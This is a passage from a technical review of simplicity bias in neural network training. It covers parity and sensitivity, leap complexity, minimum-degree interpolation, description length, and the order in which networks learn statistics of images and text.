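Layer normalisation can supply the amplification, because dividing a layer's values by a very small spread turns small differences into large ones. But the spread also depends on the weights, and a slight change in them can destroy the effect. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by the sharpness of a transformer *T* with weights θ,

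$$L_{\rho,n}(T)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\lVert\Delta\rVert=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2,$$

which is the average squared change in the output after a random change of size ρ to the weights.

They prove that, for a transformer with outputs +1 and −1 that is much wider than it is deep, sharpness on long strings is at least roughly as(*f*)/*n*, however small ρ is. For parity this ratio is 1, equal to the error of a network that outputs 0 on every string. For majority it shrinks as 1/√*n*, and for the single-bit function as 1/*n*, so the theorem predicts no difficulty with either.

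Training runs on strings of 4 to 30 bits were consistent with the theorem. Sharpness rose steadily with string length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority and the single bit. In runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. The theorem describes the loss surface near a solution, not how training reaches it, but a narrow minimum is plausibly hard to find.

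A scratchpad, which lets the network write down intermediate results, removes the difficulty of learning parity. The network outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays low at any length. Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness even for strings of about 300 bits. The final function is still parity, with the same short program, so this result supports the view that the obstacle is the sensitivity of each step.

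Average sensitivity may still be the wrong summary. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count the strings on which no single flip changes the output. They prove that a transformer with random weights, width *D* and *L* layers almost surely has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

such strings among those of length *N*, once *N* is large enough. The function that outputs the first bit has none, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. Almost every transformer therefore fails to compute it on long enough strings with a fixed margin of confidence. Majority has exponentially many such strings and escapes the theorem, although its average sensitivity grows as √*N* while the first bit's stays at 1.

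In practice, Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn both functions at moderate lengths. The theorem may not apply until strings are quite long. For a two-layer transformer of width 65, the bound is *N*^11, which exceeds the total number of strings until *N* reaches 67. The theorem also concerns random weights, and training can reach solutions that random draws never hit. For instance, gradient descent on an ordinary regression converges to a single point. The theorem shows that average sensitivity and the count of insensitive strings can disagree, but no experiment has yet shown transformers failing to learn the first-bit function.

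### A rival solution with lower sensitivity

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on data where two functions predict the training labels almost equally well. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each bit of the string with some probability before using it as input. They tested on strings with no flipped bits to see whether the networks had learned the function that generated the labels.

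With this kind of noise, a simpler function can predict the training labels better than the true function. Suppose the label is 1 only when two bits are both 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.35. When the network sees two 1s, the chance that both were originally 1 is 0.65², or about 42%. The best strategy is therefore to always predict 0, which has an error of 25%, compared with about 29% for the true function. No function predicts better than the true one under this noise when the target is parity, or majority of an odd number of bits, which helps explain why transformers learned sparse versions of both from noisy strings.

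For their main test, Peters and colleagues chose a target function whose rival had nearly the same error on noisy strings but far lower sensitivity. Transformers learned the rival, while LSTMs learned neither function and memorised the training data. When the team added a term to the loss that rewards sensitivity, the transformers learned the target, but only for a narrow range of reward sizes.

This is stronger evidence for a low-sensitivity bias than the parity comparisons, because changing the reward for sensitivity changed the solution while the architecture and data stayed the same. The experiment did not match the two functions for description length, so the rival may also have been shorter to describe. The reward failed on another target, the majority of four bits out of 30, where the rival was much more accurate on the noisy strings.

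### When a network runs out of time

A network can also fail on a complex target because training stopped too early. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and fully connected networks (MLPs) on strings of *d* bits. The label was the parity of half the bits, and the networks had to learn which bits those were. Each network trained for 10,000 updates of 256 examples each.

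With 8,000 training examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, both architectures reliably learned the rule for 16-bit strings. The rule has an average sensitivity of 8, the same as a random table. Filling in the unseen inputs with 0 would have fitted the data with an average sensitivity of about 1.9, so neither architecture learned the least sensitive fit. With ten times as many examples, the MLP learned the rule for 22-bit strings.

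The transformer behaved differently as the data grew. The table shows its accuracy on 18-bit strings under the fixed number of updates, and when the number of updates grew with the data so that each example appeared about 320 times.

| Training examples | Fixed budget: training / test | Growing budget: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
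| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples, the network fitted nearly all its training data but reached only 53.7% test accuracy, because it had memorised the examples. With 80,000 examples, test accuracy was 50.1% because training was slow and the network had not yet fitted even the training data. More updates raised both training and test accuracy to 100%. Test accuracy near chance can therefore mean that the network learned a different solution, or only that it had not yet learned any.

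Paren also gave some examples the wrong label. Transformers tolerated the wrong labels better than MLPs but were more affected by string length. At the same width setting, however, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP, and only the transformer used weight decay and dropout. Both discourage memorisation, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

In a further test, the inputs contained six parity features: five weak ones that each agreed with the label 60% of the time and a strong one that always did. With 8,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly but failed to use the strong feature when it was long enough, typically ten bits or more. Drawing fresh examples throughout training improved the MLP but often made the transformer worse.

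### Equal degree, unequal cost

Degree and average sensitivity are equal for a single product of bits, so parity experiments cannot separate them, but experiments on sums of products can. For example, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ both have degree 3, but networks learn the second much faster.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, explain the difference with a measure called leap complexity. When the products are put in order, each one introduces some number of new inputs. The leap is the largest of these numbers, under the order that makes it smallest. The single product introduces three inputs at once, so its leap is 3. The sum introduces *x*₁, then *x*₂, then *x*₃, so its leap is 1.

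The reason is that the gradient for learning the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is small at the start of training. Suppose there are *d* inputs, each +1 or −1, and each weight into a hidden unit starts at about 1/√*d*. The unit's output contains this product in an amount proportional to *w*₁*w*₂*w*₃. Changing *w*₁ changes that amount at a rate proportional to *w*₂*w*₃, or about 1/*d*. Gradients from single examples are noisy, and averaging the noise down to 1/*d* takes about *d*² examples.

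For the sum, the term *x*₁ gives *w*₁ a strong signal immediately. Once *w*₁ is large, *x*₁*x*₂ gives *w*₂ a strong signal, and then *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ does the same for *w*₃. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target with leap *k* takes about *d*^(*k*−1) steps, and never fewer than about *d*, when every step uses a new example. Kernel methods cannot use the intermediate terms in this way, and the number of examples they need depends on the target's degree.

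| Target | Degree | Mean degree | Leap | SGD steps | Examples for a kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | *d*² | *d*³ |
| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ | 3 | 2 | 1 | *d* | *d*³ |
| The same pattern up to *x*₁*x*₂⋯*x*₇ | 7 | 4 | 1 | *d* | *d*⁷ |

With 100 inputs, *d*² steps is 10,000 and *d* steps is 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last row separates leap from the other measures most clearly. Its target has a higher degree, a higher mean degree and a longer formula than *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, yet it should take fewer steps for large *d*. The table also shows that how hard a target is to learn depends on degree in the kernel regime and on leap when the network learns features.

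In a simulation with 100 inputs, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 hidden units on a sum of four products, which contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs respectively. The network learned the products in that order, and the error plateaued before each new one. Their proofs cover only two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, separate training of the layers and limits on the size of the weights. The general statement remains a conjecture, which allows exceptions for some combinations of coefficients when the inputs are +1 and −1.

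Leap complexity measures how hard it is for training to reach a function, so it does not directly predict which of two exact fits a network will learn. It also does not match the LSTM results. The LSTMs learned the parity of 40 bits, which has leap 40, but failed to learn the parity of four bits, which has leap 4.

### Inputs that never appear in training

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) tested which exact fit a network learns by removing a whole region of the input space from training. The networks were trained on every input outside that region, but many functions agree on all of those inputs and differ only on the missing ones.

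For example, suppose the target is *x*₀*x*₁, and training never includes inputs where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are both −1. On the three remaining combinations, *x*₀ + *x*₁ − 1 gives the same outputs and has degree 1 instead of 2. On the missing combination, the target is 1 and *x*₀ + *x*₁ − 1 is −3. Transformers trained on 15-bit inputs learned a function very close to *x*₀ + *x*₁ − 1.

The team calls such a solution the minimum-degree interpolator. Among all functions that fit the training data, it has the least squared weight on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on. They proved that training approximately reaches this solution in a random features model, where only the output weights train, if the units meet certain conditions. The random features contain only small amounts of the high-degree products, so using those products requires large output weights, and the fit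 with the smallest norm avoids them. They proved a similar result for linear networks when one input stays fixed throughout training.

One of their targets also sets degree against description length. It arranges 15 bits in a circle and adds up the products of every three neighbours:

$$f(x)=x_0x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_{14}x_0x_1.$$

Training leaves out the inputs where *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are all −1. The minimum-degree interpolator replaces the first product with

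$$1-(x_0+x_1+x_2)+(x_0x_1+x_0x_2+x_1x_2)$$

and keeps the other 14. A short loop can compute the target, while the interpolator needs the same loop plus an exception for three of the bits. The transformers and the random features model both learned functions very close to the interpolator. In this experiment, low degree beat the shorter program.

The same target also separates degree from average sensitivity. Average sensitivity, computed as the sum of |*S*| f̂(*S*)², is 15 × 3 = 45 for the target. For the interpolator it is 51, with 14 × 3 from the products it keeps and 9 from the replacement. The networks therefore learned the function with the higher average sensitivity. Dividing by the total squared weight, as the mean degree does, reverses the order, giving 3 for the target and about 2.4 for the interpolator. Any claim that networks are biased toward low sensitivity therefore needs to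 specify whether sensitivity is corrected for the size of the output.

The preference for low degree has exceptions. A random features model whose units square their input gives single bits no priority over products of two bits. With ReLU units the preference is weaker, because products of three or any larger odd number of bits are rarer than their degree suggests. Very large learning rates can leave more weight on high-degree products, as can scaling a network so that it learns features strongly. The preference can also fade for targets that depend on many bits, and for transformers that attend only to earlier positions.

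A bias toward low-degree functions can hurt generalization when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a minimum-degree learner ignores every input variable that stayed fixed in training, so it fails whenever the target depends on one. For parity on 15-bit strings, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues prove that the minimum-degree interpolator trained only on strings with at most six −1s has a squared error above nine million, even though every correct output is 1 or −1.

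### Why a small norm does not mean a short description

Researchers often treat a small weight norm as a sign of a short description. Formal languages, sets of strings defined by an exact rule, can test this assumption. One example is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In a series of papers that includes work from 2025, Lan, Chemla, Katzir and colleagues built networks that compute such rules exactly. These networks were optimal under an objective that adds the network's description length to its error, but not when an L1 or L2 penalty on the weights replaced the description length.

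A norm penalty has this effect because of how the error and the penalty change near an exact solution. The prediction error is at its minimum there, so if it is a smooth function of the weights, shrinking them by a small amount ε raises the error only in proportion to ε². The penalty falls in proportion to ε. For a small enough ε, the penalty falls by more than the error rises, so no exact solution with a non-zero weight can be optimal, however weak the penalty.

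Take a recurrent network that counts letters. It multiplies its running total by a weight *w* at each step, then adds 1 for an a and subtracts 1 for a b. With *w* = 1, the total returns to zero exactly when the numbers match. With *w* slightly below 1, the total leaks, and after *n* a's and *n* b's it equals

$$-\frac{(1-w^n)^2}{1-w}\approx -n^2(1-w).$$

With *w* = 0.999, the total is 0.1 away from zero after ten of each letter. If the network signals the end of the string when the total is within 0.5 of zero, it first makes a mistake at *n* = 23, where it stops one b too early. The difference would hardly show on a training set of short strings.

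Changing a weight from 1 to 0.999 lowers both the L1 and the L2 norm, but it lengthens the description, because 0.999 takes more digits to write than 1. A description-length objective therefore favours 1 unless 0.999 improves the predictions enough to outweigh the extra bits. Evidence that training favours small norms is therefore not evidence that it favours short descriptions, and weight decay can push a network away from an exact rule.

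These results concern the solutions that training would reach if it could fully minimise the objective. They do not show that SGD is biased towards short descriptions. If anything, the need to change the objective suggests that ordinary training lacks a strong enough bias towards them. Gradient descent also cannot minimise description length directly, because description length changes in jumps as the weights change.

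### Measuring length in the network's own language

Defenders of description length can reply that the experiments measured it in the wrong language, since parity is short in Python but transformers do not run Python. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for their own results. An LSTM resembles a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. An automaton needs two states to compute the parity of all 40 bits, but it can need up to 81 for the parity of four scattered bits (sparse parity), because it also has to keep track of its position. In circuits, which resemble transformers more closely than automata do, sparse parity is the easier of the two.

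Unlike sensitivity alone, this reply fits the reversal between the architectures, but Bhattamishra and colleagues offered it after seeing the results. RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer, shows why choosing the language afterwards is risky. Hahn and Rofin show that RASP has a simple program for parity at every length, which implies that transformers should learn parity easily. Other researchers have suggested that a restricted version, RASP-L, may be unable to express parity. If the restriction serves only to exclude functions that transformers fail to learn, it cannot explain those failures.

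If we measure description length by the network's own prior over functions, networks with random weights favor functions with short descriptions by definition, because a short description then just means a high prior probability. The claim that networks favor such functions can then be tested only on trained networks.

One can still test the reply by fixing the language first. Yang and colleagues did something close to this by changing what a language model could read. In the usual arrangement, the model writes all its intermediate steps into one text and can read all of it. In the recursive arrangement, it solves each subproblem in a separate text. The usual arrangement allows short rules that rely on surrounding text, such as copying an earlier value that happens to equal the answer. The theory predicts that both arrangements will do well on problems like those in training, but that these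 shortcuts will fail on other problems. In the experiments, the usual arrangement matched the recursive one on familiar problems when it had enough data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on sequences only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive one stayed accurate.

A sharper test could compare the parity of the first four bits of a 40-bit string with the parity of four scattered bits. The two targets have the same sensitivity, degree and leap, and they should be equally hard for a fully connected network because it has no built-in order of positions. An automaton needs nine states for the first target and up to 81 for the second. LSTMs should therefore learn the first from far fewer examples if automaton size is the right description length for them, and equal difficulty would show that it is not.

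## The order in which networks learn natural images and text

Parity and similar targets separate the measures of simplicity, but few real tasks resemble these targets. For photographs and text, researchers instead save copies of the network, called checkpoints, throughout training. They then look for a simpler model or a statistic of the data that accounts for each checkpoint's behaviour.

### A linear classifier explains the first gains

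Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared checkpoints with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Equal accuracy would not show that the two work alike, because they could be right about different images. The team therefore used mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let *F* be the network's predictions, *L* the linear classifier's and *Y* the labels. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is

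$$\mu=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L).$$

The last term is what the network's predictions still reveal about the labels to someone who already knows the linear classifier's predictions.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and the network and the linear classifier are each right 80% of the time. The network's predictions then provide 0.28 bits of information about each label. The linear classifier explains all of this information if the two always agree, but only about a third if their errors are independent, because the network's predictions then add 0.18 bits to what the linear classifier's predictions provide.

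Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks with plain SGD on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Until a network became as accurate as a linear classifier, that classifier explained almost all of the network's performance. When the task was to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier explained 80% of the performance of a network that had just matched its accuracy, compared with 31% for an artificial classifier with the same accuracy and random errors. For this task, the team searched for the linear classifier that best matched the network, which raises the 80% figure somewhat, but the search covered only linear classifiers.

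Nakkiran and colleagues then compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each small network explained the large one's performance up to some point in training, after which the amount it explained levelled off, although the stages were less distinct for four and six layers. The six-layer network explained 72% of the large network's performance, against 40% for a classifier with random errors. The number of layers is a rough measure of complexity, and they leave open which measure is right.

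The comparison uses only images from the data set. A network early in training can agree with a linear classifier on nearly all of them and still have a complicated decision boundary in the space between them. So the result does not show that the early network has low frequency or low sensitivity over all inputs.

### Means, then covariances, then higher orders

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured that networks use low-order statistics of the data first during training. They called this the distributional simplicity bias.

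In the simplest case, a single unit learned to separate points in two rectangles. Its weights first pointed along the difference between the two class averages, then turned towards the best direction that can be calculated from the averages and covariances. Finally, fourth-order statistics moved them towards the direction that separates the classes perfectly. The boundary was a straight line throughout, so the unit used statistics of increasingly high order without learning a more complex function. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) also makes this point.

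Refinetti and colleagues built substitute versions of CIFAR-10, called clones. They trained one ResNet18 on the real images and one on each clone, all from the same starting weights, and tested every network on real images. The table shows how long each network trained on a clone matched the test accuracy of the one trained on real images.

| Clone | How the team made the images | Steps with equal accuracy |
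|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Random draws with the mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| WGAN | One image-generating network per class, checked to match means and covariances | About 1,000 |
| cifar5m | A diffusion model, with labels from a separate classifier | About 2,000 |

Each step used 128 images, so 50 steps cover about an eighth of the training set and 2,000 steps cover it about five times. In the first 50 steps, the network gained no accuracy from the real images beyond what it could have learned from their means and covariances.

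The result also held for a vision transformer and for a ResNet18 pre-trained on ImageNet. The ResNet18 experiment addresses the objection that random initial weights could explain the result. A unit with random weights adds up many unrelated inputs, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution, which could make an untrained network insensitive to higher-order statistics. The pre-trained network's weights were large and strongly correlated, yet it went through the same stages.

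The evidence is weaker beyond the second order. Ideally, one clone would match the data up to the third order and have no higher-order structure, another would do the same up to the fourth, and so on. No such distributions exist, so Refinetti and colleagues used image-generating networks to make the clones. These clones probably differ from CIFAR-10 at the third or fourth order, but networks trained on them stayed about as accurate as networks trained on CIFAR-10 for a long time. Refinetti and colleagues infer that only part of the information at each order matters at a given stage of training. They compared only accuracy, so the two sets of networks could have made different mistakes.

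In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training on real images and testing the checkpoints on altered ones. This shows more directly what a network responds to.

One test gave images of one class the mean and covariance of another. For a single number, this means subtracting the old mean, multiplying by the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one, and adding the new mean. For an image, the multiplication uses a matrix, chosen to change the images as little as possible on average. A network unaffected by the change would almost never assign the images to the new class. After about 1,000 training steps, one convolutional network assigned more than 40% of the altered CIFAR-10 images to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

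In the other test, they removed higher-order information by generating images that match a class's low-order statistics and are otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked early on images that matched the distribution of each pixel but had independent pixels, and it peaked later and higher on images that also matched the covariances between pixels. On some data sets, early checkpoints classified the independent-pixel images better than real ones.

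Later in training, accuracy on the artificial images fell, often below chance, so the loss curve was U-shaped. The effect was small on MNIST because means and covariances are almost enough to draw a recognisable digit. The loss could rise even if the networks still used means and covariances, because the artificial images also have unnatural higher-order statistics, which mislead a network that has learned to use such statistics.

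Belrose and colleagues offer a partial explanation. For an input with a single coordinate and mean *m*, one can expand the average loss as

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)]=\ell(m)+\frac{\ell''(m)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}(x-m)^2+\frac{\ell'''(m)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}(x-m)^3+\dots$$

In a Taylor expansion of the loss, each statistic of the data is multiplied by a derivative of the loss and divided by a factorial, so higher-order statistics should contribute little at the start. Training can then increase the derivatives, and with them the contribution of the higher orders. This suggests that networks learn lower-order statistics first but does not prove it, partly because ReLU networks do not have such an expansion.

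### From single words to longer sequences

An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* adjacent words or tokens. A unigram model predicts each word from its overall frequency, and a bigram model predicts it from the word before. Belrose and colleagues proved that *n*-gram frequencies are the counterpart of means and covariances for text. If we represent each position by a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the word there, the average of each entry is the frequency of the corresponding word. The product of two entries from different positions is 1 only when both words occur at their positions, so its average is the frequency of the pair.

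In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) found that the predictions of both LSTMs and transformers first approached unigram frequencies, then bigram frequencies, and then moved away from both. Belrose and colleagues saw the same order when they tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, on text generated from *n*-gram frequencies. The loss on unigram and bigram text reached a low point between about 64 and 256 steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The second fall did not happen with images. They attribute it to in-context learning, because later checkpoints predicted the artificial text better the more of it they had in context.

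In the largest study of this kind, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models included transformers, as well as Mamba and RWKV, two designs that process text through an internal memory. Using sentences that did not occur in the training data, they measured the correlation between each checkpoint's predictions and *n*-gram probabilities. The correlation peaked first for single words, then for each longer sequence in turn, up to five words.

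A weighted sum of three quantities explained most of the variation in the models' predictions: a word's overall frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. At its peak, the sum explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. This peak came when word frequency had its greatest influence, before the models did well on standard tests. After the earliest training steps (the first 128 in the smallest model and the first 32 in most others), the sum always explained at least half of the variation.

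Late in training, the models still showed traces of the early stages, giving common words more probability than the five-word statistics justified. This excess was larger in smaller models. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) found sets of transformer weights that are both necessary and sufficient for bigram predictions.

The two parity targets ranked in opposite orders for transformers and LSTMs, but on text both architectures pass through the same early stages. This similarity fits the conclusion of Michaelov and colleagues that the task of predicting the next word may be the largest factor in this order of learning.

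An *n*-gram covers only adjacent words. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) studied interactions between words at any distance. In a model with two-word interactions, "hot" and "dog" each add a fixed amount to the score for a missing word such as "mustard". With three-word interactions, the model can also add a separate amount when "hot" and "dog" appear together.

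To make clones of English text that include interactions among only a limited number of words, the researchers used simplified attention layers whose weights on positions do not depend on the input. The models square the values between layers, which multiplies existing combinations of words together. A model with *n* layers can therefore represent interactions among at most 2^(*n*−1) + 1 words. This limit is two words for one layer, three for two layers and five for three layers. The researchers trained these models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and sampled new text from them.

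Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the real articles and tested it on the clones. For about 20 passes through the data, its loss was similar on all the clones. After about 60 passes, the loss stopped improving on the low-order clones but kept falling on the high-order one. They also trained a simplified three-layer model on artificial data with four-word interactions. Its loss plateaued at the lowest value achievable with two-word interactions, and again at the lowest value achievable with three-word interactions. These plateaus resemble the stepwise learning that the theory of effective units describes.

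*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that models trained to remove noise from images also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones. The bias therefore extends beyond networks that predict labels or words.

### Frequency during training on real images

Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, ran the first tests of frequency on photographs. They applied a Fourier transform along the direction in which the training images vary most, and found that networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fitted the low-frequency part of the labels first. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, found the same along other directions. However, low frequencies also make up most of the variation in the labels along these directions in both data sets, so a network that fitted the largest component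 first would give the same result.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues reduced this problem by adding their own waves to the CIFAR-10 labels. Networks fitted waves of low enough frequency almost immediately, but did not fit the highest-frequency ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more easily.

The team made the labels vary as a wave along directions that correspond to coarse or fine patterns in an image. At the same frequency, networks learned the wave more easily along the coarse patterns, which also vary most in natural photographs. The team suggests that the data may cover those directions more densely, that fine patterns may be too faint in photographs, or that convolutional networks may favour coarse patterns whatever the data.

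As training continued on CIFAR-10, frequency fell within classes. On ImageNet, it also fell within classes in ResNets, but in CoAtNets, which combine convolution with attention, frequency rose even within classes.

Noisy labels make the pattern even less regular. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020), in *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, shuffled 10% of the labels in three image data sets and trained for 1,000 epochs. At each epoch, they drew a short line in a random direction through each of 500 training images and applied a Fourier transform to the network's outputs along that line. Training went through three stages.

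| Stage | Shuffled labels | Test error | Share of high frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Mostly not fitted | Falls quickly | Low frequencies enter first |
| Middle | The network memorises them | Rises slightly | Rises quickly |
| Late | Still memorised | Falls again | Falls |

To help explain the last stage, the team trained a network to separate two lines of points in three-dimensional space, with one point mislabelled. Along the line containing that point, the network's output kept gaining high frequencies to fit it. Perpendicular to the line, the output became smoother once the network had memorised the point. Lines in random directions through photographs mostly leave the region where the data lie, so measurements along them would mainly show the smoothing.

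This is evidence against the claim that networks move steadily from low to high frequencies, but it is consistent with networks learning low frequencies first. It also means that researchers who report rising or falling frequency need to specify where in the input space they measured it.

### Why the two kinds of order are different claims

Frequency is a property of the function a network computes, while the order of a statistic is a property of the data it learns from. Suppose one class has inputs at −1 and 1, and the other has all its inputs at 0. The classes have equal means but different variances, so a second-order statistic separates them. Dividing every input by ten leaves the order at two but makes the frequency ten times higher, because the label now changes over a tenth of the distance.

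The single unit trained on rectangles shows the reverse, moving from first-order to fourth-order statistics while its boundary stayed straight. The five-slab and seven-slab coordinates also separate the two measures because they differ in frequency but not in order.

A third, distinct claim is that networks learn a linear function first. A linear classifier can depend on fourth-order statistics, as the single unit did. Conversely, the best boundary between two classes with different covariances is usually curved, even if both classes are Gaussian and so have no higher-order structure.

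In photographs and text these properties mostly go together, so the experiments on natural data cannot rank the definitions.

### Common patterns or simple patterns

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also raise the possibility that networks are biased only towards patterns that are common in the training data. These patterns may happen to have low order and low frequency because of nature or the way people collect data. The simplicity of what networks learn first would then come from the data.

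The two explanations are hard to separate for text, even in principle, because a short sequence is always at least as common as any longer sequence that contains it. For example, "of the house" cannot occur more often than "of the", which cannot occur more often than "the". A network that learned the most common patterns first would therefore go through the *n*-gram stages in the observed order. The theory of deep linear networks also gives some support to the idea that common patterns are learned first, since those networks learn the strongest correlations first, whatever their form.

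Experiments on artificial data suggest that this explanation is incomplete. When Rahaman and colleagues gave the fastest sine wave ten times the amplitude of the slowest, their network still learned the slowest one first. In the noisy slab experiment, networks used the less reliable linear feature and ignored the fully reliable slabs. A defender could reply that each slab covers only a fraction of the examples and so is a less common pattern than a single threshold. That reply depends on what counts as a pattern, which the explanation must define before anyone can test it.

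An experiment on images could weaken the differences between class means and strengthen the higher-order differences until the higher-order ones predict the labels better. If networks still used the means first, commonness or strength alone could not explain that order.

Biderman and colleagues also describe a case that no one has tied to an existing account of simplicity bias. OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold2, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. During training, it seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another. According to *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, a review of the field, separate training runs tended to start with a one-dimensional version of the structure. Early predictions are close to the final prediction projected onto the line that preserves the most spread, and later ones are close to its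 projection onto the plane that does so.

Several definitions could fit this after the fact. The predicted positions form a three-column matrix, which has rank 1 when the points lie on a line through their centre, so the sequence looks like rank rising from one to three. The line also captures the largest part of the variation, which fits a preference for strong patterns. Its direction depends only on covariances, which fits a preference for low-order statistics. Biderman and colleagues ask whether any of these theories could have predicted the result, which would be better evidence than fitting it afterwards.

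### Learning something first does not make the final solution simple

A network that first learns a nearly linear classifier can later memorise random labels, and its final function is then complex by most measures. The order of learning matters for the final network only if training stops early or something keeps the early solution in place.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a network retains what it learns in the first stage of training. In their experiments, the linear classifier explained as much of the network's performance at the end of training as it had at the end of the first stage, even after the network had fitted every training example. They also proved that fitting noise can be harmless in a linear model where one coordinate agrees with the label in all but a fraction *p* of the examples. Each example also has a 1 in another coordinate, chosen at random from so many that training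 examples almost never share one. SGD uses these extra coordinates to fit the wrong labels. A new example almost always has its 1 in a different coordinate, so the memorised labels do not affect its prediction, and test accuracy approaches 1 − *p*.

However, the theorem does not show that the order of learning is responsible. It holds for any starting weights within certain limits, including zero, so the model need not begin with the simple classifier. The final weights also do not depend on which part the model learned first, because SGD can reach only one minimum of the loss from a given start.

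A network can also need a more complex representation during learning than in its final solution. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, analysed the parity of *k* bits in a string of *D* bits. Once the relevant bits are known, a number of units proportional to *k* can compute the parity, however large *D* is. To discover those bits from gradients with a fixed level of noise, a network must start with units that compute many different functions. For *k* above 2, the number of different functions needed grows at least as fast as *D*^(*k*−2). With three relevant bits, doubling the length of the string at least doubles this number, while the final solution stays the same size.

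## Experiments that alter the bias and measure generalisation

Networks that generalise well often compute simple functions, but this does not show that a bias towards simple functions causes the good generalisation, because an easy task can lead to both a simple function and a low test error. A stronger test is to change the bias, keep the data and training error the same, and measure whether the test error changes. If the bias causes good generalisation, weakening it should raise the test error on simple targets but make little difference, or even help, on complex ones.

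No setting changes only a network's preference for simplicity. Experimenters have altered the size of the initial weights, the optimiser, and the activation function (the function, such as ReLU or tanh, that each unit applies to its weighted sum). All three also affect how fast a network trains and how far its features change. Changing any of them can shift several measures of simplicity at once, in which case the experiment shows that some kind of simplicity matters but not which kind.

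### Larger initial weights in tanh networks

If the initial weights of a deep tanh network are small, two similar inputs become more alike with every layer. If the weights are above a certain size, the layers amplify small differences, so flipping one input bit can change the output unpredictably. Physicists call the first regime ordered and the second chaotic.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this transition to weaken the bias towards simple functions. They point out that earlier studies of random networks could hardly vary the bias, so some other property of the networks might have produced the good generalisation. In tanh networks, unlike ReLU ones, larger initial weights weaken the prior's preference for simple functions.

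Their networks had seven input bits and ten hidden layers of 40 units. A parameter σ, varied from 1 to 8, set the spread of the initial weights. For each target function, they trained 1,000 networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fit every training label, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 made many more errors than those with σ = 1. The gap narrowed as the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the target rose, and both kinds of network did badly on the most complex targets. With σ = 1, the most common learned function was typically simpler than the target, while networks with σ = 8 typically learned functions more complex than the target.

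### Why a slightly weaker bias can cause overfitting

The prior of the σ = 8 networks still strongly favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it makes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. They explain why this bias is not enough by counting functions.

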